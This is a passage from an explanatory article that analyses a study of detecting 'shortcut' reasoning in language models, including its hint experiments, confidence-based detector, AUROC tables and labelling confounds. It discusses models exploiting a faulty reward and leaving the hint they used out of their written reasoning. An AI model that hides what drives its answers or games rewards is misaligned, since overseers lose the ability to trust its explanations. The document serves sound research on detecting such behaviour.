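| The model is unsure and ignores the hint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The hint helps a little | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| The model depends on the hint | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

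In the second row, the hint has no effect, but a quarter of the comparisons still get the label, including half of those where the answer is right with the hint. The label is most reliable on questions that the model almost never solves without the hint. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult mathematics questions, which helps, but they measured difficulty with a different model, Llama 3 8B, so the tested models may have been able to solve some of them fairly often.

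As with other matched pairs, the remedy is to subtract the opposite outcome, where the model is wrong with the hint and right without it. This leaves exactly the effect of the hint:

$$p_h(1-p_0)-(1-p_h)p_0=p_h-p_0$$

Over many questions, this gives a fair estimate of the hint's average effect, even with one answer per version. To say anything about a particular question, researchers need several answers to each version. With *n* answers to each, the estimated effect has a standard error of

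$$\sqrt{\frac{p_h(1-p_h)+p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

With eight answers, the standard error is about 0.11 for the last row of the table, which is small compared with the effect of 0.90. For the third row it is about 0.24, which is larger than the effect. Detecting that effect reliably would take about 64 answers, which would reduce the standard error to 0.09.

Even with more samples, we can't tell which individual answers came from the hint. If a model is right 95% of the time with the hint and 40% without it, at least 55 of every 95 correct answers depend on the hint. The other 40 might have been correct anyway, but we can't identify them from the scores. It would be more accurate to estimate the hint's effect on each question than to label single answers "shortcut" or "faithful".

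Setting the randomness to zero makes the result repeatable, but the added sentence about a professor could still change the answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. The ARC results suggest that even a harmless change in wording can do this. A control prompt could say that a Stanford professor finds the question interesting, without suggesting an answer. A wrong hint would be even more informative. If the professor recommends 41 and the model answers 41 when almost any number is possible, coincidence is unlikely, so even a single answer is fairly strong evidence that the model followed the hint.

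### Does the model decide too early?

Zhang and colleagues wanted to detect shortcut reasoning without asking each question twice. They reasoned that a model using a hint should settle on its answer early, while a model solving the problem should become confident gradually. At the end of each reasoning step, they therefore make the model start its final answer, and look at the probabilities it gives to the next token. Their confidence score is

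$$C=\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token *i*. The score is zero if the model is certain and falls as it becomes less sure. With two possible tokens, for example, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 give −0.13, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give −0.69. They then calculate the area under the curve of confidence over all the steps. A large area means that the model was confident from early on.

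For Qwen2.5-3B, they report these AUROC values, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Shortcut | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Stated hint | 0.784 | 0.637 |
| Hidden hint | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Faulty reward | 0.928 | 0.773 |

When mathematics questions included a stated hint, a randomly chosen shortcut answer showed earlier confidence than a randomly chosen faithful one about 78% of the time. For the faulty reward, another table in the paper gives 0.904 instead of 0.928, but both figures are high. The method is weaker on programming questions. Zhang and colleagues point to the longer answers these questions require as a reason, and the first token probably reveals less about a long answer than about a number.

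TRACE, a slower method, samples eight answers from each partial piece of reasoning. It did better than the early-confidence method on mathematics with the hidden hint (0.923) and the faulty reward (0.941), but worse with the stated hint (0.702), and took about 11 times as long per mathematics question. GPT-4o, which only read the written reasoning, was less accurate at detecting shortcuts than the early-confidence method, as would be expected if the tested models often leave the hint out of their explanations.

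Noisy labels could explain part of the low score for stated hints. Suppose the method would reach an AUROC of 0.9 with perfect labels, but a quarter of the answers labelled as shortcuts are really faithful ones that chance put in the wrong group. The measured value would then be

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.5=0.80$$

The models had no special training to use the stated hint, so they may have ignored it more often than the hidden one, which would create more opportunities for such errors. Labelling the questions based on repeated answers would show how much of the difference this explains.

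A confound could also make the method look better than it is. The definition of a faithful answer doesn't make clear whether the prompt included the hint. If the shortcut answers came from prompts with a hint and the faithful ones from prompts without, the method could succeed just by detecting a likely answer in the prompt. A fairer test would keep the hint in every prompt and compare questions the model can reliably solve on its own with questions it can't.
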